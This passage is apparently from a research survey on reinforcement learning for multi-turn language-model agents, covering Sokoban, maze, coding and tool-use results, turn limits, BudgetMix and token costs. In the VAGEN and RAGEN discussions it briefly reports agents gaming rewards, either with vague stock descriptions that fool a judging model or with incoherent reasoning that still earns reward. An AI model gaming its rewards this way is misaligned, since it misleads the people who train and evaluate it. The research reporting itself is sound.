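If recent attempts took 8 turns on average and 30 at most, the limit drops to 19, halfway between the two. The limit never rises, because an average can't exceed a maximum. If the average stays at 8 and some attempts always use the full allowance, the next limits are 13.5 and 10.75. The limit stops falling when all attempts take the same number of turns, so the rule doesn't force the agent down to one turn. The rule also doesn't restrict the number of actions per turn, so an agent can meet the limit by sending longer batches, which requires it to predict further ahead.

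### Results in a single turn

The table below gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Shu and colleagues also tested the models on harder puzzles than those in training: Sokoban on a 10 by 10 board, Sokoban with three boxes, and a 15 by 15 maze. The interactive model's scores on the two harder Sokoban puzzles are swapped between the paper's main results and its ablation, which tests each component separately. For these two scores, the table follows the ablation, because the accompanying text also gives 41.26 as the three-box score.

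| Model | Sokoban | Maze | Taxi | Sokoban, larger board | Sokoban, three boxes | Larger maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.29 | 1.95 | 5.60 | 0.84 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| Trained on entire plans | 49.12 | 75.04 | 38.92 | 2.34 | 0.35 | 26.51 |
| Trained interactively | 64.21 | 83.74 | 39.16 | 46.83 | 41.26 | 36.52 |
| WMAct | 78.57 | 88.14 | 62.16 | 52.68 | 49.90 | 50.59 |
| OpenAI o3 | 98.83 | 95.70 | 72.66 | 90.23 | 85.16 | 93.36 |
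| OpenAI o4-mini | 83.20 | 93.75 | 83.98 | 69.14 | 62.89 | 78.52 |
| GPT-5 | 96.88 | 99.61 | 36.72 | 91.41 | 87.89 | 97.66 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 60.94 | 94.14 | 66.41 | 34.77 | 29.30 | 68.36 |

Plain interactive training beat entire-plan training by 15 points on Sokoban and 9 on the maze, but by only 0.24 on Taxi. With 2,048 attempts per model, chance would produce a difference of about 1.5 points, so interaction by itself added nothing measurable on Taxi. WMAct's 23-point gain on Taxi came entirely from the modifications.

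The largest differences are on the harder Sokoban boards, where the entire-plan model almost always failed. With three boxes, it solved about 7 of 2,048 attempts, fewer than the roughly 28 it had solved before training. What it learned on two-box boards did not help with a third box and may have hurt. The interactive model still solved more than 40% of attempts on both variants, though it is unclear which of its two scores belongs to which variant.

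Shu and colleagues attribute the collapse to false beliefs. A model that never sees the result of a move can learn a wrong rule that happens to work on the training puzzles, and RL then reinforces the rule. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the interactive agent trains on more varied boards. An entire-plan model sees only starting boards, while an interactive agent begins each turn from a position that its own moves created, including awkward ones. This variety may help it on unfamiliar boards, much as Ross and colleagues' imitation learner benefited from training in the situations it reached itself. Giving the entire-plan model extra puzzles that start from such mid-game positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

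The OpenAI models show that planning in a single pass need not collapse in this way. GPT-5 lost only 5 points on the larger Sokoban board and 9 with a third box. The two strongest models, o3 and GPT-5, solved nearly every standard board without feedback, which fits the theory that enough accurate thinking can replace observation when the rules and the board are visible. But their scores are weak evidence about how best to train a model, because they may be far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model and OpenAI may have given them extensive interactive practice. Shu and colleagues write that WMAct surpassed Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the standard tasks, but their figures show this only for Sokoban.

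Single-pass planning also had a limit in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), where reasoning models' performance on simplified Sokoban puzzles fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Tools for checking and solving formally stated planning problems helped only modestly. The researchers suspect a limit in the models' architecture that longer thinking may not overcome. The tests date from January 2026, and newer models may well plan further.

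Interactive practice might also teach a model to use feedback, which a single-turn test can't measure. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained by single-turn RL became good at solving problems but poor at revising their answers, which they tended to repeat when told to try again. If the same holds for puzzles, the entire-plan model would fall even further behind in a test that allowed several turns.

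### Where the gains came from

Shu and colleagues tested the parts of WMAct separately on Sokoban only.

| Training | Standard | Larger board | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 64.21 | 46.83 | 41.26 |
| With scaled reward | 73.68 | 50.78 | 48.05 |
| With scaled reward and shrinking limit, $\tau = 50$ | 77.73 | 52.93 | 47.56 |
| With scaled reward and shrinking limit, $\tau = 100$ | 78.57 | 52.68 | 49.90 |
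| With scaled reward and shrinking limit, $\tau = 150$ | 74.71 | 49.95 | 44.24 |
| With a step penalty of 0.1 | 72.43 | 49.32 | 45.46 |

On standard boards, WMAct and entire-plan training differ by 29 points. Interaction accounts for 15 of these, the scaled reward for 9 and the shrinking limit for 5. On the harder boards, interaction accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

The evidence for the shrinking limit is weak. The limit added about 2 points on each of the harder variants, but changing $\tau$ moved the scores by more than that. With $\tau = 150$, the model did worse on both harder variants than with no shrinking. Shu and colleagues give one score for each setting and no spread across repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

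They also compared the shrinking limit with an older way to discourage wasted moves, a fixed penalty for every step. The penalty did worse on all three kinds of board, and they conclude that it makes the agent short-sighted. But they tried only one size of penalty, and a smaller one might have done better. If a solved puzzle is worth 1, a penalty of 0.1 per action cancels the reward after ten actions, and a 20-action solution scores lower than giving up at once.

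The most important missing comparison is an entire-plan model trained with the scaled reward, which Shu and colleagues didn't test. The scaled reward doesn't require interaction, because a program can count the effective moves in a complete plan just as easily. On Taxi, interaction alone added nothing, so the whole 23-point gain could have come from a better reward that would have helped the entire-plan model too.

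It is also unclear whether the two methods used the same amount of computation. Shu and colleagues give the batch size and token limits but not the number of training rounds, the tokens each method generated or the moves it made in the game. Methods can make the same number of attempts, or take the same number of game steps, and still use different amounts of computation. For example, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares three ways of training on Sokoban by the number of real game steps each takes, but one of them also ran about 33 million random simulated playouts, which don't count as real steps.

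Interaction may also have helped by making early success more common. Before training, the model solved 3.29% of standard Sokoban boards in a single turn. If all boards were equally hard, about three quarters of its groups of eight attempts would have contained no success, leaving RL with little to reinforce. An agent with 30 turns probably succeeded more often from the start. In that case, interaction would help training by making solutions easier to find, and starting the entire-plan model on easier boards might have the same effect.

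### Did the model internalise the game?

During training with WMAct, the model's single-turn accuracy gradually approached its multi-turn accuracy. Shu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had internalised knowledge it had previously obtained from the environment's feedback.

The two scores converge partly because of the method. As the turn limit falls, the multi-turn condition becomes more like the single-turn one, so the scores would tend to converge even if the model had learned nothing about prediction. The plain interactive model is better evidence because it had no shrinking limit, yet its score on Sokoban without feedback rose from 3% before training to 64% after. It must have learned something from practice in turns that it could use in a single pass, though perhaps only good habits. Shu and colleagues also report modest gains on mathematics, coding and general-knowledge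 tests after training on the puzzles, but they never ask the model to predict the result of a given move.

The effect depended on the starting model. When Shu and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that solved no Sokoban or maze puzzles at the start, practice in turns didn't improve its single-turn performance in the same way. They attribute this to a lack of reasoning habits such as reflection and self-correction, without which a model treats each observation as an isolated event. The experiment shows that interaction alone isn't enough, but it doesn't establish that the missing habits are the cause, because the two models also differ in age, training data and initial skill.

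### When interactive training stalls

Earlier experiments on interactive training had similar problems. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Sokoban, FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice without falling into holes), a simple gambling game and the simulated shop WebShop. For the three games, they used a Qwen2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters and allowed up to five turns per attempt. They had no model that planned whole Sokoban solutions at once for comparison, so their results show how interactive training behaves but not whether it is better.

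Training often collapsed. On Sokoban and the gambling game, scores rose and then fell as the model settled on a few stock phrases that had earned reward before. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. They found that training lasted longer when they kept only the puzzles on which the model's attempts had the most varied results. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also reports that training with GRPO was unstable on Sokoban and WebShop. GRPO is an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of its group instead of using a critic. However, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found stable learning with several algorithms.

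Wang, Wang and colleagues also varied how many actions the agent could take before seeing the board again. It solved 12% of the Sokoban puzzles with one action per turn, 34% with up to six and 22% with seven. At least part of the rise must come from having more moves available, because an agent with five turns and one action per turn can make only five moves, too few for many boards. The rise may therefore not mean that an agent should avoid checking the board after every move. The fall with seven actions might suggest that it shouldn't go too long without looking.

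Some of their other results raise doubts about what the agents learned. Over 200 rounds of training on Sokoban, the average length of the model's thoughts fell from 307 tokens to 90. A version trained without thinking solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for the version that thought first, and it did better on a variant with a new vocabulary (26.2% against 18.8%). Some agents wrote incoherent thoughts or described things that weren't on the board, and still earned high rewards. This looks like the over-reliance on feedback that Shu and colleagues describe. An agent that can check the board after every few moves gains little by predicting it, and rewarding only success doesn't encourage the agent to keep thinking.

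Even when the thoughts stay varied, they may have little to do with the puzzle. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that a model can write many different thoughts that would fit one board as well as another. They call this template collapse and describe it with the identity

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the model's input and $Z$ its reasoning. $H(Z)$ measures how varied the reasoning is overall. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much it varies when the input stays the same, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much it depends on the input. Researchers usually monitor $H(Z \mid X)$, which can stay high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero.

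To detect the problem, they calculated how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every input in a batch, and checked whether its true input gave the highest probability. If the reasoning ignores the input, this happens only by chance, or 1.56% of the time with 64 inputs. Measures of this kind correlated with success across training runs (up to +0.39), while measures of variety had slightly negative correlations. A model can't be simulating a board in its chain of thought if the thought would be equally likely for any other board. Dependence on the input is therefore necessary for an internalised world model, but not sufficient, because a thought can depend on the board and still be wrong about it.

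Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the collapse to rewards that don't vary. If every attempt at a puzzle earns the same reward, RL has no basis for preferring one attempt to another. The model is then trained only by the general-purpose terms that many training recipes add to keep the model's outputs varied and the model close to its starting point. These terms push its reasoning in the same direction whatever the input. Dropping the puzzles with the least varied rewards raised a 3-billion-parameter model's best Sokoban score from 12.9% to 28.9%.

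This suggests another reason why WMAct's scaled reward may have worked. Once a model solves a puzzle on all eight attempts, a plain reward gives every attempt the same score. The scaled reward can still separate them, because a solution with no wasted moves scores 1 and one with five wasted moves out of 20 scores 0.75. The gain might therefore come from the more informative reward, whether or not the model learned more about the game. Leaving out the general-purpose terms may also have helped WMAct avoid template collapse.

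### Rewarding the model's predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explicitly rewarded prediction in *VAGEN*, whereas Shu and colleagues hoped it would develop without direct rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that accepts images as input, using Sokoban, a non-slippery FrozenLake, navigation through rooms, a robot arm and a drawing task. Each version of the training required the model to write something different before acting. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

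| What the model writes before acting | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot arm | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Any reasoning it likes | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| A description of the current state | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| A prediction of the next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Both, with the full VAGEN training | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

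Full VAGEN training adds a reward on every turn. A separate language model compares the agent's description and prediction with the true states and gives each up to half a point. The training also assigns credit to each turn before dividing it among the turn's tokens, so it can reward a good prediction on turn two without also rewarding a bad one on turn four.

Requiring predictions had mixed effects. On Sokoban, the model that only predicted the next state did worse than the one that wrote nothing. Predictions helped on the robot arm, and combining description and prediction gave the best average of the five formats. The Sokoban score rose from 0.61 to 0.79 only with the full training, which changes both the rewards and how they are assigned to individual tokens. Credit assignment seems to matter a great deal, since other RL algorithms using the same written format scored between 0.18 and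 0.38 on Sokoban. When an interactive agent does poorly, the cause may therefore be the algorithm more than the interaction itself.

Some agents also exploited the reward for predictions by learning stock descriptions vague enough to satisfy the judging model in almost any situation. Shu and colleagues object to such prescribed formats because they think the formats limit what a model can learn for itself, but they didn't test this by training their own model with VAGEN's format. VAGEN has no entire-plan model either, and it tests its agents with feedback. It therefore provides evidence on how an interactive agent should reason, but not on whether interaction teaches more than planning in one go.

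Even when training on predictions improves performance, the predictions may not be the reason. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict what it would see after each action in the household game ALFWorld. They rewarded one version for matching the true next observation, another for matching an observation from a different moment, and a third at random, by coin toss.

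| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved on one attempt | Steps spent going in circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.75 | 11.48 | 24.69 |
| Matching the true observation | 57.00 | 37.30 | 3.26 |
| Matching a wrong observation | 27.25 | 34.55 | 2.13 |
| Coin toss | 52.75 | 30.41 | 1.92 |

Training on wrong observations made the model's predictions worse but preserved nearly 90% of its performance gain. The coin toss preserved 73%. All three versions repeated themselves less and compared more options before acting, which may explain much of the gain. When Che and colleagues removed the list of possible actions from the prompt, the model with accurate predictions solved fewer tasks than the other two (9% against about 14%).

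The finding complicates the results of *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), in which more training before RL on how the environment behaves generally led to better RL performance. Part of that benefit may not have come from accurate knowledge of the environment.

Che and colleagues didn't test WMAct, which has no prediction targets to corrupt, but researchers could run a similar control by training an agent turn by turn, showing it boards from other attempts instead of the results of its own moves, and then testing it in a single turn. If it still beat a model trained on entire plans, accurate feedback could not explain the advantage.

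## Training experiments: how gains depend on the number of turns allowed

Shu and colleagues gave every model a single turn in their final test, while most other researchers test an agent with as many turns as it had in training. Two studies from 2026 varied the number of turns allowed in the test. In the larger study, interactive training helped less when fewer turns were allowed, and on some tasks the trained agent did worse than the model it started from.

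### Counting attempts and turns

Both studies use pass@(k,T), which is pass@k (at least one success in $k$ attempts) with each attempt limited to $T$ turns. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle on 5% of attempts with two turns and on 20% with five. Then

$$\text{pass@}(8,2) = 1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%, \qquad \text{pass@}(8,5) = 1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%.$$

Eight attempts of two turns take at most 16 turns. Three attempts of five turns take at most 15, and 49% of the time at least one of the three succeeds. This agent therefore gains more from longer attempts than from extra ones. If the puzzle could not be solved in two turns, more two-turn attempts would not help.

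Researchers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of recorded attempts. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts succeeded, the standard estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ recorded attempts includes a success. With 3 successes in 64 attempts, the estimate for $k = 8$ is 33%. For $k = 64$ it is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, so a problem solved once counts as much as a problem solved every time. Large values of $k$ show what a model can reach with luck. They are useful in practice only if something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

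### RL and imitation on search questions

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether RL lets an agent solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If RL only adds reliability, the model without RL training should catch up when given enough attempts, as earlier research on mathematics had found.

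They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways on the same 200 HotpotQA questions. One version learned by RL, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and up to five searches per attempt. The other learned to imitate 200 expert traces, which the researchers built by filling a template with the paragraphs that HotpotQA's annotations mark as evidence. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, two of them relevant.

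The test had 100 problems of each of three kinds. The first kind requires two searches, one of which depends on the result of the other. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film. The second kind compares two things that the agent can look up in either order. The third kind is mathematics without tools, which neither version had been trained on. The table gives the number of problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

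| Problems | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on the dependent searches and that imitation reduced it, but the differences are very small. RL gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Imitation gained three questions and lost seven, which is no more conclusive. Imitation also raised the mathematics score by five problems without any practice in mathematics, a larger change than RL's net gain of four search questions.

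Other checks also give reason for caution. A version of the RL model saved 150 training steps before the end solved 78 questions, only one more than the untrained model. The researchers also simulated fresh sets of 64 attempts from the success rates they had observed. In 95% of these simulations, the RL model solved between 74 and 80 questions, fewer than the reported 81. The simulated scores are lower because the model had originally solved some questions in only one or two of its 64 attempts. At a success rate of one in 64, it has a 37% chance of failing all 64 new attempts. On average, RL gained 5.0 questions and lost 2.7 in the simulations, a net gain of about two instead of four.

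The contrast between RL and imitation is better supported. The RL model solved nine dependent-search questions that the imitation model never solved, while the imitation model solved one that the RL model never did. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation model may have done worse because its searches varied less. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 46 for the RL model and 40 for the untrained model. The expert traces all followed one template, so the result may reflect these particular traces more than imitation in general.

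With only one attempt, the RL model was slightly worse than the untrained model on the dependent searches (33.5% against 36.3%). This is odd, because training rewarded success on individual attempts. The RL model did better only from about four attempts onwards.

The RL model's lead didn't depend on having many searches. With 64 attempts, it led by six questions with no searches, by four with one or two, by two with three and by four with five. With a single search, the untrained model solved 67 of the 100 questions that supposedly need two, and a second search added only nine. The libraries may have been too small to force the agent to search step by step, since one search over ten paragraphs can easily find the decisive one.

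On the questions with independent searches, allowing more turns lowered accuracy. With one attempt and two searches, the untrained model answered 31.6% correctly and the RL model 29.9%. With five searches, the untrained model fell to 18.6% and the RL model only to 27.8%. Zhai and colleagues prove that pass@(k,T) can't fall when $T$ rises, but the proof assumes that an agent leaves the extra turns unused, and the untrained model seems to have used them badly. RL gave no advantage with two searches, but it reduced the loss from allowing five.

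### Four tasks with fewer turns

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a stronger dependence on turns. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several tasks:

- FrozenLake, without slipping and with one step per turn.
- DeepCoder-MT, where the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails and may revise it.
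- BFCL, where the agent meets a user's requests by calling software tools.
- InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries a database.

During ordinary training, every attempt had the full turn budget. In the test, the researchers reduced the budget and told the agent how many turns it had left. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after RL with GRPO.

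| Task (full turn budget) | A quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 → 28.7 | 49.1 → 55.1 | 58.7 → 68.1 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 → 29.2 | 43.5 → 48.0 | 47.3 → 56.0 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 → 2.5 | 15.6 → 17.6 | 21.2 → 27.0 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 → 23.1 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 31.8 → 37.4 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

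The trained model led on every task when allowed all its turns, but on none when allowed only a quarter of them. The larger model did even worse with a quarter of its turns on DeepCoder-MT, where RL lowered its score from 42.8 to 31.5 while raising its score with all turns from 56.8 to 66.5.

A low turn limit makes some tasks impossible. If the shortest safe path in FrozenLake takes 20 steps, no agent can complete it in 17. But this can't explain the reversal on DeepCoder-MT, where every turn is a complete submission and a good enough programmer could succeed on the first. Zhu and colleagues also calculated the best possible scores on FrozenLake and BFCL, and both models scored well below them.

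The pattern depends partly on the training algorithm. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score, while PPO and GiGPO estimate how much each step contributed. On FrozenLake, the smaller model trained with either PPO or GiGPO scored about 38 with a quarter of the turns, compared with 30 before training. On DeepCoder-MT, however, both model sizes scored lower than before training when few turns were allowed, whichever of the three algorithms was used.

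### Recovering from mistakes

To find out where the gains came from, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' individual actions. They collected intermediate states, half from the untrained model's attempts and half from the RL model's, and had each model propose 16 next actions from every state. They scored each FrozenLake move by its exact value, which they could calculate, and each DeepCoder-MT program by how many tests it passed.

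RL improved the model's proposed actions in only 42.8% of states on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, which suggests that it had not taught the model to choose better actions in general. The researchers then introduced mistakes. On FrozenLake they made a random move that took the agent further from its goal, and on DeepCoder-MT they had a small model damage the program until it passed fewer tests. From these states, the RL model's proposals were better 65.7% and 67.3% of the time, respectively, and it went on to finish more tasks.

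| | Before training | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, finished after an introduced mistake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, finished after an introduced mistake | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| BFCL, failed tool call corrected on the next action | 27.2% | 41.4% |

The BFCL figures come from 191 failed tool calls that the two models made themselves, so the advantage is not limited to artificial errors. RL's advantage also grew during an attempt. Early on, the trained model's actions were no better than the untrained model's, and sometimes worse.

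Part of the apparent decline in single actions may come from a sensible strategy. An agent with ten submissions can send a rough program to see which tests fail. The rough program passes fewer tests than a careful one would, so it scores low as a single action, even though the feedback may lead to a better final program. This strategy can't explain the result on FrozenLake, where the calculated value of a move already assumes perfect play afterwards.

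On FrozenLake, the RL model handles positions reached by mistake better than the untrained model does, but handles other positions slightly worse. This is puzzling because a position reached by mistake is still an ordinary position on the map. One possibility is that the untrained model is more easily misled by a bad move in its history. Sinha and colleagues saw something similar when they planted wrong totals in a running sum and models without a chain of thought made more errors afterwards. RL may therefore have made the model less easily misled by its earlier moves without teaching it much about the environment.

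Zhu and colleagues also propose that RL teaches a model to combine ordinary actions into successful sequences. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the RL model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. However, the RL model's complete successful attempts were far more probable under the RL model than under the untrained one. The first result fits the proposal because it suggests that RL didn't rely on unusual actions. The second would be expected after almost any training, because text sampled from a model is on average at least as probable under that model as under another.

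*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) provides contrary evidence on recovery from errors. Li and Cai used another language model to find errors in Qwen3-8B's unaltered attempts on BFCL and on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Without further training, the model later repaired only 19% of its faulty steps. Ordinary RL reduced the number of errors but left the share repaired largely unchanged. Li and Cai had to add training attempts that restarted from a faulty state, with a hint about what had gone wrong, to raise that share by about 2.5 percentage points.

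The two findings may be compatible. Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same mistakes to repair, whereas Li and Cai studied the mistakes each model made itself. If RL removes the mistakes that are easiest to notice, the ones that remain are harder to repair, and the recovery rate can stay flat even if the model gets better at repairing any given mistake. RL could also improve an agent's response to visible failures but do little for errors the agent has to notice by itself. A failed tool call usually produces an error message, while a call with the wrong date may run without one.

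### BudgetMix

Ordinary RL gives a program that passes on the first submission the same reward as one that passes on the tenth. Zhu and colleagues address this with BudgetMix, which varies the turn budget during training without changing the reward rule. For each task in a training batch, it picks one of ten budgets at random, from 10% to 100% of the full allowance, which on DeepCoder-MT means one to ten submissions. The prompt includes the budget and the turns remaining, and an attempt that runs out of turns earns no reward.

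All attempts at the same task have the same turn limit. This matters because GRPO compares attempts with one another, and if some had two turns and others ten, training could penalise an attempt merely for having had fewer turns. With a limit of one turn, the model can earn a reward only by getting the program right immediately, whereas with ten it can also learn to test and revise.

The next table compares ordinary RL with BudgetMix, again for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

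| Task | A quarter of the turns | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.7 → 37.6 | 55.1 → 61.1 | 68.1 → 72.0 | 72.4 → 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 29.2 → 38.1 | 48.0 → 54.3 | 56.0 → 60.5 | 59.0 → 61.2 |
| BFCL | 2.5 → 8.5 | 17.6 → 23.0 | 27.0 → 30.5 | 30.2 → 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 → 28.9 | 32.2 → 37.7 | 37.4 → 42.9 | 46.0 → 47.5 |

Across both model sizes and all three algorithms, BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 points when the model was allowed a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and 1.3 with all of them. The model therefore improved in short attempts without getting worse in long ones. The average training budget was only 55% of the full allowance, so BudgetMix probably also used fewer turns in training.

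BudgetMix also helped with single actions. During ordinary RL on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for complete attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With BudgetMix, that quality held steady or rose slightly. In the comparison from identical states, the ordinary RL model had not consistently proposed better actions than the untrained model. The BudgetMix model did so more consistently.

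Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the prompt. A model trained only with ten turns was never given a prompt that allowed two, and may act as if it could revise later, whereas a model trained with BudgetMix has learned to adjust to the stated number. To separate this effect from a general improvement in decisions, the researchers could hide the budget during the test and measure how much of the gain remained.

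### Why a short limit might help

Limits on turns can also help for reasons unrelated to foresight. In several experiments, researchers raised the limit during training, the opposite of what Shu and colleagues did. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that agents trained on search tasks with up to ten turns learned quickly at first, but their performance then collapsed. With five turns, training was stable but levelled off. Starting with few turns and adding more gave the best results. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes a similar trade-off on websites. Agents with five turns learned fast but soon got worse with further training, while a limit of 20 slowed learning because it was hard to tell which actions had earned the reward.

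*Long-MDR* (2026) also raises the turn limit during training, up to 75 turns, for agents that do research online. Its explanation is that an inexperienced agent uses extra turns to prolong attempts that will fail anyway. Short attempts use less compute and make it easier to connect a success with the actions that led to it.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, measured where extra turns stop helping. They trained separate 7-billion-parameter models with fixed limits between 10 and 80 turns. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the score rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, and then stayed roughly level. On BFCL it levelled off from about 20 turns. They then let the limit move in both directions according to

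$$K_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,K + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10),$$

where $K$ is the current limit and $P_{90}$ is the length within which 90% of recent successful attempts finished. If the limit is 50 and $P_{90}$ is 12, the new limit is 47.2, and it keeps falling towards 22 unless successful attempts become longer.

| Limit during training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
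| Fixed at 15 turns | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 turns | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| Growing steadily to 50 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Free to grow or shrink | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

The adjustable limit did best in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues tested on tasks with a maximum of 50 steps, so their gains don't depend on a shortage of turns in the test. A limit that suits the agent's current ability may make training more effective. BudgetMix could benefit in the same way, since half of its training tasks have no more than half of the full budget. But a better training signal alone would probably improve scores at every budget, whereas BudgetMix's advantage was nearly six times as large with a quarter of the turns as with the full budget.

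### Recovery or foresight?

The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained with a fixed, generous turn budget were no better than the untrained model at most single steps, lost their advantage when few turns were allowed, and did best after something had gone wrong. If interaction had taught them how their environment behaves, they should have chosen better actions from the start and needed fewer chances to correct mistakes. BudgetMix and Shu and colleagues' WMAct, which restrict turns during training, both do better than ordinary interactive training when the test allows few turns.

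Together, the two studies suggest that agents allowed many turns in training learn more about how to recover from mistakes than how to think ahead, and that they learn to think ahead when they can't rely on having another turn. Neither study tested this inference directly.

The strongest evidence against it comes from Shu and colleagues' own results. Their plain interactive model, which was allowed up to 30 turns throughout training, still beat the entire-plan model in the single-turn Sokoban test, and shrinking the turn limit during training added little. Training with many turns can therefore teach a model more than how to recover from mistakes.

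The tasks may explain the difference. Pushing a box into a corner ends a Sokoban attempt, so even an agent with 30 turns has to think before it pushes. A failed program uses up one submission and the agent can try again, so learning to recover from mistakes is much more useful. The studies also define a turn differently. Shu and colleagues let the agent send several actions at once, which requires some prediction, while Zhu and colleagues allowed one action per turn, so their agents could always see the result of an action before choosing the next.

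The training differed too. Shu and colleagues used PPO, one of the two algorithms whose gains on FrozenLake held up when turns were scarce, while the main results of Zhu and colleagues come from GRPO. WMAct also changes the reward, and that change helped more on Sokoban than the shrinking limit did. The models started from very different levels. Shu and colleagues' model could solve hardly any Sokoban puzzles before training, so almost any useful practice would have raised its score. Qwen3-4B already solved 34% of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns, so its score had further to fall.

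Even a clear gain with few turns doesn't necessarily come from a better world model. On DeepCoder-MT, an agent succeeds on its first submission mainly by writing a correct program, and it can get better at programming without getting better at predicting what the tests will return. FrozenLake is a closer test of prediction, because choosing a good move depends on knowing where it leads. But there, too, Zhu and colleagues scored the agent's moves and didn't ask it to predict the next state.

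## Test-time comparisons: spending tokens on thinking or on acting

A developer who can't retrain a model still has to decide whether to use extra tokens for longer thoughts, more turns or fresh attempts. Studies have compared these options without retraining the models, and the results depend heavily on the task and on which resources the researchers count.

### What a turn costs

On every turn the model writes a thought and an action, but first it has to read its context. If the task description takes $P$ tokens and each turn adds $d$ more, then over $n$ turns the model reads

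$$nP + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. The amount it writes grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the amount it reads grows roughly with the square.

Caching makes rereading cheaper. The server stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so on the next turn it processes only the new text. The discount varies widely between models. In *Second Thought*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that in July 2026 cached tokens cost 2% of the normal input price with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 20% with MiniMax-M3 and the full price with Qwen3.6-Plus. They ran agents based on these models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software bugs. On average, the DeepSeek agent took 56 turns per bug, wrote 23,800 tokens and reread 1.27 million cached ones. Rereading made up about a quarter of its bill, compared with 84% for the Qwen agent, which reread a similar amount.

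Suppose two agents can both solve a task whose description takes 2,000 tokens. One thinks for 20,000 tokens and submits its whole plan in a single call. The other takes 20 turns, writing 250 tokens and receiving 250 tokens of observation in each. The table uses the DeepSeek and Qwen prices and an assumed writing speed of 141 tokens per second for both agents, the speed Sun and colleagues measured for DeepSeek.

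| Cost | One long thought | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 135,000 |
| Price at DeepSeek's rates | 0.59 cents | 0.34 cents |
| Price at DeepSeek's rates, without caching | 0.59 cents | 2.03 cents |
| Price at Qwen's rates | 4.0 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Time, if each call takes 1.3 seconds to run | 143 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Time, if each call takes 10 seconds to run | 152 seconds | 235 seconds |

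The agent that works in turns writes a quarter as many tokens, but it is more expensive at Qwen's rates and slower if its actions take long to run. A study that counts only written tokens would always favour it.

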